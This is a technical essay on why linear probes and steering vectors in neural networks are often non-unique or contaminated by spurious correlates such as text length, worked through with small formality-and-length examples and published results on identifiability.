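# How non-identifiable representations mix stable features with spurious correlations

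## Probes, steering vectors and the question of uniqueness

Each layer of a neural network computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, and passes it to the next layer. Researchers who study the internals of these networks often assume that a human concept, such as formality or truthfulness, corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, meaning a weighted combination of the numbers that increases with the amount of the concept. They can use the direction to read the concept from an activation, or push the activation along it to change what the model does.

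Probing and steering both depend on having the right direction. Many directions may fit the available data equally well, in which case the direction is not unique. The direction may also be contaminated, meaning that it includes something that merely accompanied the concept in the examples. The two problems are related, but one can occur without the other.

### Finding a direction and using it

Researchers often find a concept's direction with a linear probe, a small classifier trained on a network's activations while the network stays frozen. They collect activations from inputs with the concept and from inputs without it, then search for a weight vector v and an offset b such that z·v + b is positive for every activation z in the first group and negative for every one in the second. The vector v is perpendicular to the boundary between the groups and serves as the concept's direction. Lysnæs-Larsen,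 Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, fit such probes to an image-recognition network for 148 concepts, including "building", "dog" and "car".

The difference of means is simpler. It subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average activation with it. This requires no search, so the same examples always give the same vector. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, compute such vectors from 50 pairs of prompts per trait, each pair contrasting high and low expression of a trait such as formality or politeness. One of their models is Llama-3.1-8B, whose activations have 4,096 entries. To steer the model, they replace the activation h at a middle layer with h + αv, where v is the steering vector and α sets the strength, and run the remaining layers on the result.

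Suppose someone looks for a formality direction by comparing solicitors' letters with text messages. Four in five of the letters are long, but only one in five of the messages are. For simplicity, let one coordinate of the activation be +1 for formal texts and −1 for informal ones, and let another be +1 for long texts and −1 for short ones. The average formality coordinate then differs by 2 between the groups, and the average length coordinate by 1.2 (from −0.6 to +0.6). The difference of means is (2, 1.2), about 31 degrees away from pure formality, so steering with it also raises the length coordinate.

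Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues write in *Identifiable Steering via Sparse Autoencoding of Multi-Concept Shifts* that steering has traditionally relied on contrastive pairs that vary in a single target concept. These texts vary in two concepts, and the calculation doesn't show this.

### When is a direction unique?

A quantity is identifiable when the available observations determine it uniquely, up to a stated set of harmless changes. For steering vectors, the usual harmless change is rescaling. Doubling v and halving α leaves αv unchanged, so v and 2v count as the same direction. Solutions that the observations cannot distinguish form an equivalence class. For example, the equation x + y = 2 has infinitely many solutions, all on one line, and the equation alone doesn't determine which one is correct.

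Whether a direction is identifiable therefore depends on what one can observe, and for neural networks "identifiability" can refer to at least three different questions.

A layer can be changed to produce Ah instead of h, where A is an invertible matrix, and the next layer's weights can be changed to undo this. Venkatesh and Kurapath note in an appendix that the altered network computes exactly the same outputs, although every direction at that layer has moved. Inputs and outputs alone therefore cannot distinguish the altered network from the original. Identifiability theorems state the further assumptions under which training does determine the representation.

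Labelled activations from a frozen network do not always determine a single concept direction. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues train each probe on 50 positive and 50 negative images, in a space with far more than 100 dimensions, and find that a flat boundary separates the positive and negative training images perfectly for all 148 concepts. If a boundary leaves a margin between the two classes, a slightly tilted one also separates them. Without regularisation (a penalty on large weights), their loss function also has no finite minimum on such data, so the resulting direction depends on the optimiser. Stochastic gradient descent tends towards the boundary with the widest margin, while Adam, another standard optimiser, gives noticeably different weights.

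A steering vector's effect on behaviour may not identify a unique direction. Suppose that adding a vector v makes a model's replies more formal. If the later layers ignore some other vector w, then adding v + w has the same effect, so we can't tell from the replies which of the two is "the" formality vector. Braun et al. (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, report a related but weaker result, since they found similar average performance rather than identical behaviour. They built steering vectors from seven types of prompt, and the vectors often pointed in different directions, yet no prompt type clearly beat the others.

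Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Even if training completely determined a network's representation, many directions in it could still fit the same hundred labelled examples.

### Stable and spurious

"Spurious" is harder to define than "not unique", and the literature has at least three approaches.

The causal approach considers what would happen to the concept if the feature were changed. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues call a correlation spurious when the feature helps to predict the concept but is "not causally necessary" for it. Length is not causally necessary for formality, because a solicitor's letter cut to one sentence is still formal.

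Wang and Jordan (2021), in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, give a formal version, with a somewhat different condition. They consider a set of images X that annotators have labelled by looking at them. Y is the label and Z = f(X) is a feature of the image. Y(Z = z) denotes the label that the image would have received had the feature taken the value z, all else equal. The non-spuriousness of the feature is then its probability of sufficiency, a notion from Judea Pearl's work on causality:

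PS = P( Y(Z = z) = y | Z ≠ z, Y ≠ y )

The score measures how often the label appears when the feature is added to examples that have neither. A dog's face scores high because annotators will label a picture "dog" once the face is painted into it. Grass scores low, even if it is highly correlated with dogs in the dataset, because adding a lawn to a picture of a car does not make annotators label it "dog". Length also scores low as a feature for formality, since padding out a text message rarely makes it formal.

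Wang and Jordan treat necessity separately and call it efficiency. They measure it as P( Y(Z ≠ z) ≠ y | Z = z, Y = y ), the probability that removing the feature removes the label. A feature can be sufficient without being necessary. For example, adding the compound feature "dog face and four legs" to a picture is enough to earn the label "dog", but a dog with one leg missing is still a dog. Wang and Jordan call this feature inefficient, but it passes their test for non-spuriousness. It would count as spurious by the wording in *Probing the Probes*, even though both definitions are causal.

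Datasets also don't contain counterfactual labels. Wang and Jordan can only bound their measures from observational data, and even that requires fairly demanding conditions.

The invariance approach compares datasets instead of using interventions. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) start with photographs of cows and camels. If 80% of the cows in one collection stand in green pasture and 90% in another, the link between "cow" and "green" is strong, but they consider it spurious because it varies. Each collection is an environment, which can mean a place, a time, an instrument or an experimental condition. They call a representation invariant if the same classifier on top of it is optimal in every environment. For the usual loss functions, this means the expected label, given the representation, is the same in every environment.

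A small example of theirs is worth working through. X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂:

X₁ ← noise with variance σ²
Y ← X₁ + noise with variance σ²
X₂ ← Y + noise with variance 1

The environments differ in σ². A least-squares regression of Y on both variables gives weights of 1/(σ² + 1) on X₁ and σ²/(σ² + 1) on X₂. These are 0.09 and 0.91 when σ² = 10, and 0.05 and 0.95 when σ² = 20. Regressing Y on X₁ alone gives a weight of 1 in both environments. The regression on both variables predicts better within each environment, but it relies almost entirely on X₂, which is an effect of Y, and its weights change with the environment.

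The approach works only if the spurious relation varies across the available environments, as *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) explains for text classifiers. If formal texts are longer to the same degree in every collection, comparing the collections will not show that length is a spurious feature.

Finally, a correlation may count as spurious because it is not what the developer wanted. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, read 287 machine-learning papers to see how researchers use the word. In 12 papers, researchers rely on causality. In far more, they judge a correlation by whether it generalises to new data (126 papers), is relevant to the task (104), does social harm (80) or is one that a human would use (53). Some papers fall into several groups. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness usually reflects the developer's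 intentions and is rarely a property of the data. On this reading, length is not a contaminant for someone who wants to detect texts that look like official correspondence.

One of their examples shows how the definitions can disagree. The phase of the moon affects both the range of the tides and the brightness of the night. Brightness therefore predicts tidal range but doesn't affect it, since lighting the beach with a floodlight would not change the tide. The correlation is spurious in the causal sense. But it holds month after month, so a comparison of different years would classify it as stable, and it is useful to someone who only wants to forecast tides.

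The relation no longer holds, though, if the comparison includes floodlit harbours. The result of the invariance test depends on the range of environments. Arjovsky and colleagues consider a very wide range, including hypothetical interventions such as switching off the sun, which brings the invariance definition close to the causal one. The two definitions are not close when the range covers only "natural coastlines over the next ten years".

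For directions in a network, the practical choice is to define stability as invariance across a stated range of settings. A feature is stable if its relation to the target concept holds across that range. A spurious correlate predicts the concept in the data at hand but not across the range. The user's purpose still determines which concept and range to state.

### From "not unique" to "contaminated"

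The abstract of *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, from a 2026 workshop at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, reports that steering vectors are non-identifiable because many different vectors have practically the same effect on behaviour. It concludes that non-identifiable representations "conflate stable signals with spurious correlations", which makes monitoring deployed systems for drift unreliable. The fuller paper by Venkatesh and Kurapath does not repeat the quoted sentence in its abstract, discussion or conclusion.

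Non-uniqueness alone does not imply that a probe or steering vector is contaminated with spurious correlations. It means only that more than one solution exists. Whether the vector in use is contaminated depends on which solution the data and the fitting method produce.

Suppose, in the formality example, that every formal text is long and every informal one is short. Any score that gives weight a to the formality coordinate and weight b to the length coordinate, with a + b = 1, reproduces the labels perfectly. The equivalence class therefore contains pure formality (1, 0), pure length (0, 1) and everything between. A fit that minimizes the sum of the squared weights returns (½, ½), which is contaminated by length. With the same data, a researcher who knows about the problem and forbids the use of length gets the uncontaminated solution (1, 0).

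In this situation, non-uniqueness can let a model rely on spurious correlates. Wang and Jordan give an example with images. If one pixel is always a fixed function of the others, the difference between the pixel and that function is always zero in the data, so adding any multiple of it to a predictor doesn't affect the fit. They say this is why a neural network fitted directly to such data can pick up spurious correlations. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) demonstrates the range of solutions by training several models on the same image question-answering task while forcing each to rely on different features. Several of these models produce similar answers from different parts of the picture.

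For the earlier texts in which length and formality agree only four times in five, least squares on the two coordinates has exactly one solution, (1, 0), which excludes length. The difference of means is also unique, since it is given by a formula, but it is (2, 1.2) and so includes length. A direction can therefore be uniquely determined and still be contaminated by a spurious feature. This also happens in the regression on X₁ and X₂, where the least-squares solution within each environment is unique but puts over 90% of the weight on the wrong variable.

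A steering vector can also be non-unique without having a side effect. Suppose the activation has a third coordinate that no later layer uses, and a vector makes the text more formal without making it longer. Adding different amounts of the third coordinate to this vector gives infinitely many vectors with the same effect on the output, so none of them makes the text longer. If the original vector did make the text longer, they would all lengthen it by the same amount. This kind of non-uniqueness neither adds nor removes side effects on behaviour.

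D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, make much the same distinction for whole models. They call some failures structural, meaning that the best possible predictor on the training data has to use the spurious feature. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks reflected a doctor's judgement, which may have used information that was not in the image, so a model that ignored them would have scored worse. Other failures come from underspecification, where many predictors score equally well and the training procedure returns an arbitrary one.

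Structural failures and underspecification call for different checks. Retraining from another random seed should reproduce a structural failure, whereas D'Amour and colleagues find that, with underspecification, models that differ only in their seed can behave quite differently once conditions change. Agreement between repeated runs is therefore weak evidence that a formality vector does not also encode length, because the difference of means will give the same result every time.

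Showing that a probe is contaminated by a spurious correlate requires looking for the correlate itself. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained a probe for a concept such as "horse", collected the images without horses that it misclassified as positive, and trained a second probe with those as its only positive examples. Across 148 concepts, the second probes reached 74% accuracy on the original task, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes. The two probes' directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. This is fairly strong evidence that ordinary probes contain correlates of the concept, and it holds whether or not their directions are unique.

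## What training fixes in a representation and what it leaves open

Training adjusts a network's weights until its outputs fit the data. It sets no targets for the internal activations, so different internal representations may fit equally well. How much they can differ depends on the architecture and on what the network learns to predict. In some settings the data determine almost nothing about the internal coordinates, while in others they determine them up to a linear map.

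### Equal outputs from different coordinates

The altered network that Venkatesh and Kurapath describe produces Ah instead of h, for an invertible matrix A, and its next layer undoes the change. If the original network multiplies h by a weight matrix W, the altered one uses WA⁻¹ instead, and

Wh = (WA⁻¹)(Ah)

because A⁻¹A is the identity. This requires the step after h to be linear. If the network first sets the negative entries of h to zero, as many networks do, most choices of A no longer cancel. One can still reorder the coordinates or rescale them by positive amounts.

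A rotation shows what this does to concepts. In the formality example, call the formality coordinate f and the length coordinate l, and suppose the next layer computes 3f + l. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives the new coordinates

u = (f + l)/√2
v = (l − f)/√2

and the next layer needs the weights 2√2 on u and −√2 on v. For a long formal text the original network computes 3 + 1 = 4. In the rotated network u = √2 and v = 0, and the result is again 4.

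Someone who inspects single coordinates finds formality in the original network. In the rotated one, they find u, which rises with both formality and length, and v, which rises with length and falls with formality. The rotation loses no information, since f = (u − v)/√2, but the direction for formality no longer lies along an axis.

### What the inputs alone can determine

The statistics of the data might still favour one set of axes. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) reviews when this happens. It starts from factor analysis, which treats each observation as a linear mixture of hidden factors. If the factors are independent Gaussian variables with equal variance, their joint density is proportional to exp(−½‖s‖²), where s is the vector of factors. This density depends only on the distance from the origin, so rotating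 the factors doesn't change it, and we can't tell which rotation is correct even with infinite data.

Independent component analysis (ICA) removes this ambiguity by assuming that the factors are independent and not Gaussian. If formality and length were independent, f would take the values −1 and +1 equally often, whereas u would be −√2, 0 or √2 with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼, which is closer to a bell curve. Mixtures of independent variables tend to look more Gaussian than their parts, so ICA searches for the directions along which the data look least Gaussian. It recovers the original factors up to their order, sign and scale.

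The method depends on the mixing being linear. Hyvarinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that if the mixing function can be anything, there are always infinitely many solutions. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) describes a standard way to build them, the Darmois construction. For example, it can turn people's height and foot length into two independent variables. The first is a person's height percentile, and the second is their foot length percentile among people of the same height. The second is spread evenly at every height, so it is independent of the first. Starting with foot length instead gives a different independent pair, and neither pair necessarily recovers what made people tall. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) points out that independence alone would allow any observed variable to count as a hidden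 component.

This result assumes independent samples with no temporal or other structure, and it allows any smooth, invertible mixing. Hyvarinen and Pajunen found that with two variables the solution is unique up to a rotation if the mixing preserves angles and some further assumptions hold. Temporal structure in the data can also restore identifiability, as can an additional observed variable, such as a class label, that changes how the factors are distributed.

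*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves a related result about disentanglement, the attempt to learn a representation in which each coordinate follows one factor, such as an object's size or colour. The proof assumes at least two independent factors with a joint density, and a method that uses only the observations. Infinitely many one-to-one maps then leave the distribution of the factors unchanged but make every new factor depend on every old one. One such map converts each factor to a Gaussian variable through its percentiles, rotates the resulting vector, and converts back.

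The old and new factors can generate the same images, so a representation that disentangles one set of factors entangles the other. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that this holds even with infinite data.

The theorem covers arbitrary datasets, but real datasets may have structure that a suitable method could exploit. Locatello and colleagues therefore trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image datasets. The random seed and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. They also found no reliable way to identify the well-disentangled models without labels for the true factors.

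### When the factors are correlated

The impossibility theorem assumes that the true factors are independent. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) considers correlated factors, such as height and foot length. It studies variational autoencoders, which compress each image into a few numbers, called latents, and rebuild the image from them. These models usually assume that the latents are independent.

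A model that assumes independent latents, with one for height and another for foot length, would generate tall people with tiny feet far more often than they occur. It would fit the data worse than a model with one latent for overall size and another for whatever remains. Träuble and colleagues prove more generally that only an entangled representation can reach the best possible fit when the true factors are correlated, the model assumes independent latents, and a smooth invertible map exists between the factors and the latents.

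In Locatello and colleagues' theorem, the factors are independent and the disentangled solution is one of many that fit equally well, so a method might still find it by luck. Correlated factors are a worse problem because the disentangled solution then fits less well than solutions that mix the factors.

To see whether this happens in practice, Träuble and colleagues trained 4,260 models, many on image datasets in which they had made two factors correlated. In one dataset of simple three-dimensional scenes, object size was correlated with viewing angle. They trained 180 models on the most strongly correlated version and examined the one with the best disentanglement score. Two of its latents each mixed size and angle. One varied along the direction in which both factors increased together, and the other varied across it, much like u and v above.

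Träuble and colleagues could still recover the separate factors after training by realigning the latents with a small number of labels. They also found that it helped to use weak supervision during training, with pairs of images that shared some factors.

These are small image models trained to reproduce their inputs, so the result doesn't carry over directly to language models. But it shows that a training objective can favour a mixed coordinate even when the network keeps enough information to separate the two factors.

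### What prediction determines

A language model also learns from which token (a word or part of a word) follows each context, and this extra information narrows the possibilities considerably. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, show that a large family of predictive models is identifiable up to a linear map. The family includes networks that compute the probability of token y after context x as

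p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

where f(x) is the last-layer activation, g(y) is a vector of weights for the token, and the sum runs over all tokens y′.

The argument is short. Suppose a second network, with f′ and g′, gives the same probabilities, and pick a reference token y₀. Taking the logarithm of p(y | x)/p(y₀ | x) cancels the denominators, which leaves

f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)) = f′(x)·(g′(y) − g′(y₀))

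for every context and token. If activations have M entries, choose M other tokens and make the differences g(y) − g(y₀) the columns of a matrix L. Do the same for the second network to get L′. Then Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x), and if L is invertible,

f(x) = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ f′(x).

A single fixed matrix therefore converts one network's activations into the other's.

The requirement that L be invertible is part of the diversity condition. There must be more tokens than dimensions, and the token vectors must not all lie in a smaller subspace. The activations must satisfy a similar condition, which makes the conversion matrix invertible too. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, has about 50,000 tokens and roughly a thousand dimensions, so it plausibly meets the condition. An image classifier with ten classes and hundreds of dimensions does not.

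The theorem rules out the curved distortions that prevent nonlinear ICA from recovering the sources. If formality is a linear function of the last-layer activation in one network, it is linear in every network with the same outputs. But the theorem still allows the rotation that turned f and l into u and v. It also covers only the last layer. Researchers often probe and steer at middle layers, for which no comparable general result exists.

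Roeder and colleagues compare two learned representations with each other. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) emphasises that this differs from showing that either one matches the factors that generated the data. For example, two networks' representations could match each other perfectly while both mix formality with length.

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, try to connect language models to such underlying factors. They suppose that hidden concepts, each with a finite set of values, generate both the context and the next token. Let c be a full assignment of values to all the concepts, such as "formal, long, about politics". Their theorem says that, approximately,

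f(x) ≈ B · [log p(c | x)] + constant

where the bracket lists the log-probability of every possible assignment given the context, and B is a matrix. They use this to explain why linear probes work, and why subtracting the activations of two texts that differ in one concept gives a useful direction.

Besides the diversity condition, the approximation requires the context and next token together to almost determine all the concepts. This is demanding, and Liu and colleagues observe that a speaker's intent or tone may never show in a sentence. A second requirement is that, for certain pairs of tokens, exchanging one for the other changes the probabilities of the concepts very little. B may also discard information, because twenty yes-or-no concepts have over a million possible assignments, far more than the 4,096 entries of an activation in Llama-3.1-8B. Liu and colleagues report that experiments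 on simulated data and on three families of language models agree with the theory, but the theorem describes an idealised model of text.

Even if Liu and colleagues' theorem holds exactly, it doesn't exclude spurious correlates. Under the theorem, activations reflect how probable each concept is given the context. If most long texts in the training data are formal, length is evidence of formality, and a long but otherwise ambiguous passage is more likely to be formal. A model that predicts well should take this into account. Liu and colleagues place no restriction on how the concepts are related, so the theorem is compatible with activations in which length counts towards formality.

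*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) reports that ICA can in practice resolve the leftover linear map in pre-trained models, up to a small error, leaving only the order and signs of the coordinates open. Two training runs would then yield nearly the same axes. But ICA is designed to find independent components, so it isn't guaranteed to separate two concepts that occur together.

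### Nearly equal outputs

Separately trained networks never have exactly the same outputs, so the linear theorem matters in practice only if it still roughly holds when the outputs differ slightly. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) show that it may not. They measure the difference between two networks' outputs by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the probabilities are identical. Two networks can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence and still have activations that are far from linearly related.

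In their construction, each label has an arrow g(y), and the activations of inputs with that label cluster around it. In a second network, the arrows and their clusters swap positions, so "truck" has different neighbours. For a picture of a truck, both networks rank "truck" first but different labels second. Lengthening all the arrows pushes the probability of the top label towards 1 without moving the clusters, so the ranking of the other labels has little effect on the KL divergence between the networks. In a simulation, lengthening the arrows from 3 to 18 reduced this divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. A measure of linear similarity, which is 1 for linearly related activations, stayed at or below 0.001 throughout.

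Nielsen and colleagues found something similar in real image classifiers, which they trained on CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) with activations of only two entries. In one run the "truck" cluster lay between "automobile" and "ship", and in another between "automobile" and "horse". The two networks had nearly the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18) but a linear similarity of only 0.55. However, the KL divergence between their outputs was about 1.1, larger than any in the simulation. The result is therefore good evidence that networks with equal performance can have different representations, but weaker evidence that networks with nearly equal outputs can. Which clusters are neighbours also matters more when ten classes share two dimensions than it would in a large model.

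Nielsen and colleagues also define a stricter distance, based on how log-probabilities vary, so that unlikely labels count too. If two networks are within ε of each other by this measure, their representations differ by at most 2Mε, on a scale where 1 is very dissimilar. With M = 4,096, the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.00012. On small synthetic tasks, wider networks learned more similar distributions and representations, which suggests that the representations of large models may be more similar than the worst-case bound guarantees.

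Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, trained probes on the language model Qwen-2.5-7B and transferred them to Mistral-7B, a model from a different family, by fitting a linear map on unlabelled texts run through both models. They scored the probes by AUROC, for which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The toxicity probe scored 0.976 on the original model and 0.926 on Mistral, while the probe for jailbreaking (attempts to get around a model's safety training) fell from 0.974 to 0.669. A linear map thus captures much of the relation between the two models for some concepts and rather little for others. Even a successful transfer doesn't show that a probe detects only its intended concept, because a probe that relies partly on text length can still do so after the transfer.

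### What a free linear map changes

If outputs determine activations only up to an invertible matrix A, any conclusion that depends on A is partly a conclusion about the choice of coordinates. The accuracy of a linear probe doesn't depend on it. A probe with weights w gives the score w·h, and in the new coordinates the weights (Aᵀ)⁻¹w give the same score, since

((Aᵀ)⁻¹w)·(Ah) = w·h.

Every linear probe in one system has an exact counterpart in the other, so without regularisation the best probe accuracy is the same in both.

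The difference of means, d, also changes with the coordinates. It becomes Ad, and adding αAd to Ah has the same effect on the next layer as adding αd to h. In the formality example, it still corresponds to 2 units of formality and 1.2 of length, so a change of coordinates does not change the contamination. A probe's weights w, however, become (Aᵀ)⁻¹w, so using them as a steering vector may have a different effect after a change of coordinates, unless A is a rotation.

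Rotations preserve cosine similarity, but stretching does not. The directions (1, 0) and (1, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.71. Multiplying the second coordinate by 3 turns them into (1, 0) and (1, 3), and the similarity drops to 0.32. Individual coordinates change even under rotation, as in the example of u and v.

For spurious correlates, the effect on regularised probes matters most. Return to the data in which every formal text is long and every informal one is short. Minimising the sum of squared weights gave equal weight to formality and length. Now let the network store length as 3l instead of l, and let the next layer divide it by 3 again. The outputs are the same as before. Each training text has the coordinates (f, 3l), and the smallest weights that reproduce the labels are 0.1 and 0.3, which gives the score

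0.1f + 0.3(3l) = 0.1f + 0.9l.

The probe now relies almost entirely on length. If the network stores l/3 instead, the same calculation gives 0.9f + 0.1l.

These probes give different results on a short formal text, where f = 1 and l = −1. The original probe gives 0, which leaves the text unclassified, the second gives −0.8 and classifies it as informal, and the third gives +0.8 and classifies it as formal. The labels, the penalty and the network's outputs were the same in all three cases. Choosing the boundary with the widest margin doesn't avoid the problem, because stretching a coordinate changes the distances that define the margin.

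Lee and Kondor use the same idea to decide which kinds of probe make sense. They require that every probe in a family have a counterpart in the same family after any affine change of coordinates (an invertible linear map plus a shift). The family must also consist of all weighted sums of a finite list of functions. They prove that the only such families of continuous functions, apart from the one containing just zero, are the polynomials up to some fixed degree. Linear probes with an offset are the polynomials of degree at most 1. Quadratic probes, the next family, can detect whether two features agree, which linear probes cannot.

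Probes that use only a few coordinates, or a few products of coordinates, fail the requirement because a rotation spreads each coordinate over many others. Lee and Kondor tested this on 64-dimensional synthetic data with 20 random affine changes. A full quadratic probe, converted algebraically without retraining, reproduced its scores to within about 10⁻¹¹. A sparse probe restricted to the 50 products it had used in the original coordinates did far worse than predicting the average.

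However, a stable family doesn't guarantee a stable choice within it, since all three probes in the length example were linear. Lee and Kondor's argument also starts from the last layer, and they note that the relevant changes of coordinates in middle layers may not be affine.

### The frozen model

A researcher who studies one frozen model works with one particular set of coordinates and can compute exactly every activation and the cosine similarity between any two vectors. Lee and Kondor point out that fixing the model doesn't make its coordinates intrinsic to the information they carry.

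Training leaves open how to divide an activation into concepts. A long formal text has the activation (1, 1) in the original coordinates. We can describe this as one unit of formality plus one unit of length, or as √2 units of a single concept, "resembles official correspondence", which is the coordinate u. Both descriptions give the same vector, so the model's output is the same. To choose between them, a researcher needs information besides the activation, usually a set of labelled examples, in which formality and length may well occur together.

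## How a correlation in the data tilts a probe

Labelled examples can separate formality from length only if the two don't always occur together. When they usually do, the fitted direction's tilt towards length depends on the fitting method and the noise in the activations. We can calculate this tilt exactly in a model with two features.

### A model with two features

Let s be the concept that the probe should detect and c a correlate. Each equals +1 or −1, equally often. The activation is

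h = s·a + c·b + noise

where a and b are perpendicular directions of length 1, and the noise is Gaussian with variance σ² in every direction. Among examples with a given s, the average of c is ρs, so ρ measures how closely the correlate follows the concept. If ρ = 0.8, c matches s in 90% of examples, since 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

The letters and text messages fit this model, with formality as s and length as c. Length matched formality in four texts out of five, which gives ρ = 0.6, and there was no noise.

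The average activation is a + ρb when s = +1 and −a − ρb when s = −1, so the difference of means is

2(a + ρb).

With ρ = 0.6, this is the vector (2, 1.2) from before. The noise averages out. Collecting more examples doesn't remove the correlate, because a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of a + ρb.

The linear discriminant, a standard classifier, also takes account of how much the activations vary within each class. It multiplies the difference of means by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix, which here means dividing each coordinate by its variance. Along a, the variance within a class is just the noise, σ². Along b, the correlate varies too, and the variance is σ² + 1 − ρ². After rescaling, the discriminant direction is

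a + kb, with k = ρσ² / (σ² + 1 − ρ²).

Without noise, k = 0 for any ρ below 1. This is why least squares, which gives the same direction as the linear discriminant for two classes, excluded length in the earlier example. As the noise grows, k approaches ρ. The correlate acts as a second, less reliable measurement of the concept, so it helps only if the first is noisy. With σ² = 0.25, k is about 0.13 at ρ = 0.5, 0.33 at ρ = 0.8 and 0.92 at ρ = 0.99.

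When ρ = 1, the correlate always equals the concept and the model becomes h = s(a + b) + noise. The data then depend on a and b only through their sum, so swapping the two would produce the same data. Both methods return the direction a + b. With noise, no other direction is as accurate, but the examples don't show which part of a + b is the concept.

### What held-out accuracy rewards

Researchers usually judge a probe by its accuracy on examples held out from training. These normally come from the same collection as the training data and so contain the same correlation.

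Take ρ = 0.8 and σ² = 0.25, and consider a probe that gives weight 1 to the a coordinate and k to the b coordinate. Its score is s + kc plus noise with standard deviation σ√(1 + k²). If the boundary is at zero, the probe is correct with probability

Φ((1 + k) / (σ√(1 + k²))) when c matches s, and
Φ((1 − k) / (σ√(1 + k²))) when it does not,

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below x. For the difference of means, k = 0.8 and the two probabilities are 99.8% and 62.3%. In training, 90% of examples match, which gives an overall accuracy of 96.0%. If the correlation reverses, so that only 10% match, the accuracy falls to 66.0%. The same calculation for the other directions gives:

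| Direction | Training data (90% match) | No correlation (50% match) | Reversed correlation (10% match) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept alone, a | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Linear discriminant, a + 0.33b | 98.5% | 94.7% | 90.9% |
| Difference of means, a + 0.8b | 96.0% | 81.0% | 66.0% |

Someone who chose between these probes by held-out accuracy would pick the discriminant. It is less than one percentage point more accurate than the pure concept direction on held-out data, but almost seven points less accurate when the correlation reverses. With the original correlation, the discriminant's accuracy is also close to the best any linear probe can achieve, which is 98.6% at k ≈ 0.23.

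The most accurate linear probe uses the correlate whenever ρ is positive. Adding a very small weight k on b to a probe that uses only a hardly changes the noise in the score, because √(1 + k²) is almost 1. Examples in which c matches s move away from the boundary by k, and the others move towards it by k. Since matching examples are more common, the probe gains more correct answers than it loses. In D'Amour and colleagues' terms, this reliance on the correlate is a structural failure.

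The difference of means ignores how much the correlate c varies within each class, so it treats c as more reliable than it is. It therefore gives c more weight than is best for accuracy, and does worse than a alone even on the training distribution.

The angle between two directions is a poor predictor of these losses. The discriminant has a cosine similarity of 0.95 to a, which most people would consider nearly the same direction, yet its error rate rises from 1.5% to 9.1% when the correlation reverses. Comparing collections with different values of ρ would reveal the problem. Deploying the probe as a monitor on new kinds of text might also reveal it, but its errors would do more harm there.

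### The weights and the signal

A probe's weights can differ from the concept's direction even when no feature is spuriously correlated with the concept. Neuroscientists ran into this problem when they trained linear classifiers on brain recordings and took large weights as a sign of where the relevant activity was. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) uses small examples to show why this inference can fail.

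In one example, one sensor records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and a second sensor records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second recording from the first recovers the brain signal exactly, so the best classifier has weights (1, −1). The two weights are equal in magnitude, although the second sensor records no brain signal.

In another example, two classes have average recordings of (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0). The classes differ only in the first channel, but the noise in the two channels is negatively correlated. The linear discriminant has weights proportional to (1, 2), so the channel with no class information gets twice the weight of the other. This is the right choice for classification because the second channel helps cancel noise in the first. Using both channels raises the correlation between score and label to 0.92, from 0.83 with the first channel alone.

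Haufe and colleagues therefore distinguish a filter from an activation pattern. The filter is the set of weights that extracts the signal from the data, while the pattern describes how strongly the signal appears in each channel. They also give a formula for converting one into the other. For a single classifier with weights w, it is

pattern = Σw / (variance of the score)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the data. *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* applies the general form of this formula to find which areas of the cortex contributed to decoding speech. In the example with weights (1, 2), the overall covariance matrix has the rows (3.27, −0.30) and (−0.30, 0.15), so Σw = (2.67, 0). The pattern lies entirely on the first channel, as it should.

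In the two-feature model, converting the discriminant weights to a pattern increases the correlate's share rather than removing it. The covariance matrix of the a and b coordinates has 1.25 on the diagonal and 0.8 elsewhere. Multiplying it by the weights (1, 0.33) gives (1.51, 1.21), which is proportional to a + 0.8b, so the correlate's coefficient relative to a rises from 0.33 to 0.8. The pattern has this direction because the pattern of a linear discriminant always points along the difference of means.

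The conversion finds everything in the activations that varies with the score. It removes weights that only cancel noise, but a correlate remains in the pattern because it varies with the concept. Recovering a itself also requires labels for c. Regressing h on both s and c then gives a and b separately, provided that ρ is less than 1.

### Correlates in perfectly separable data

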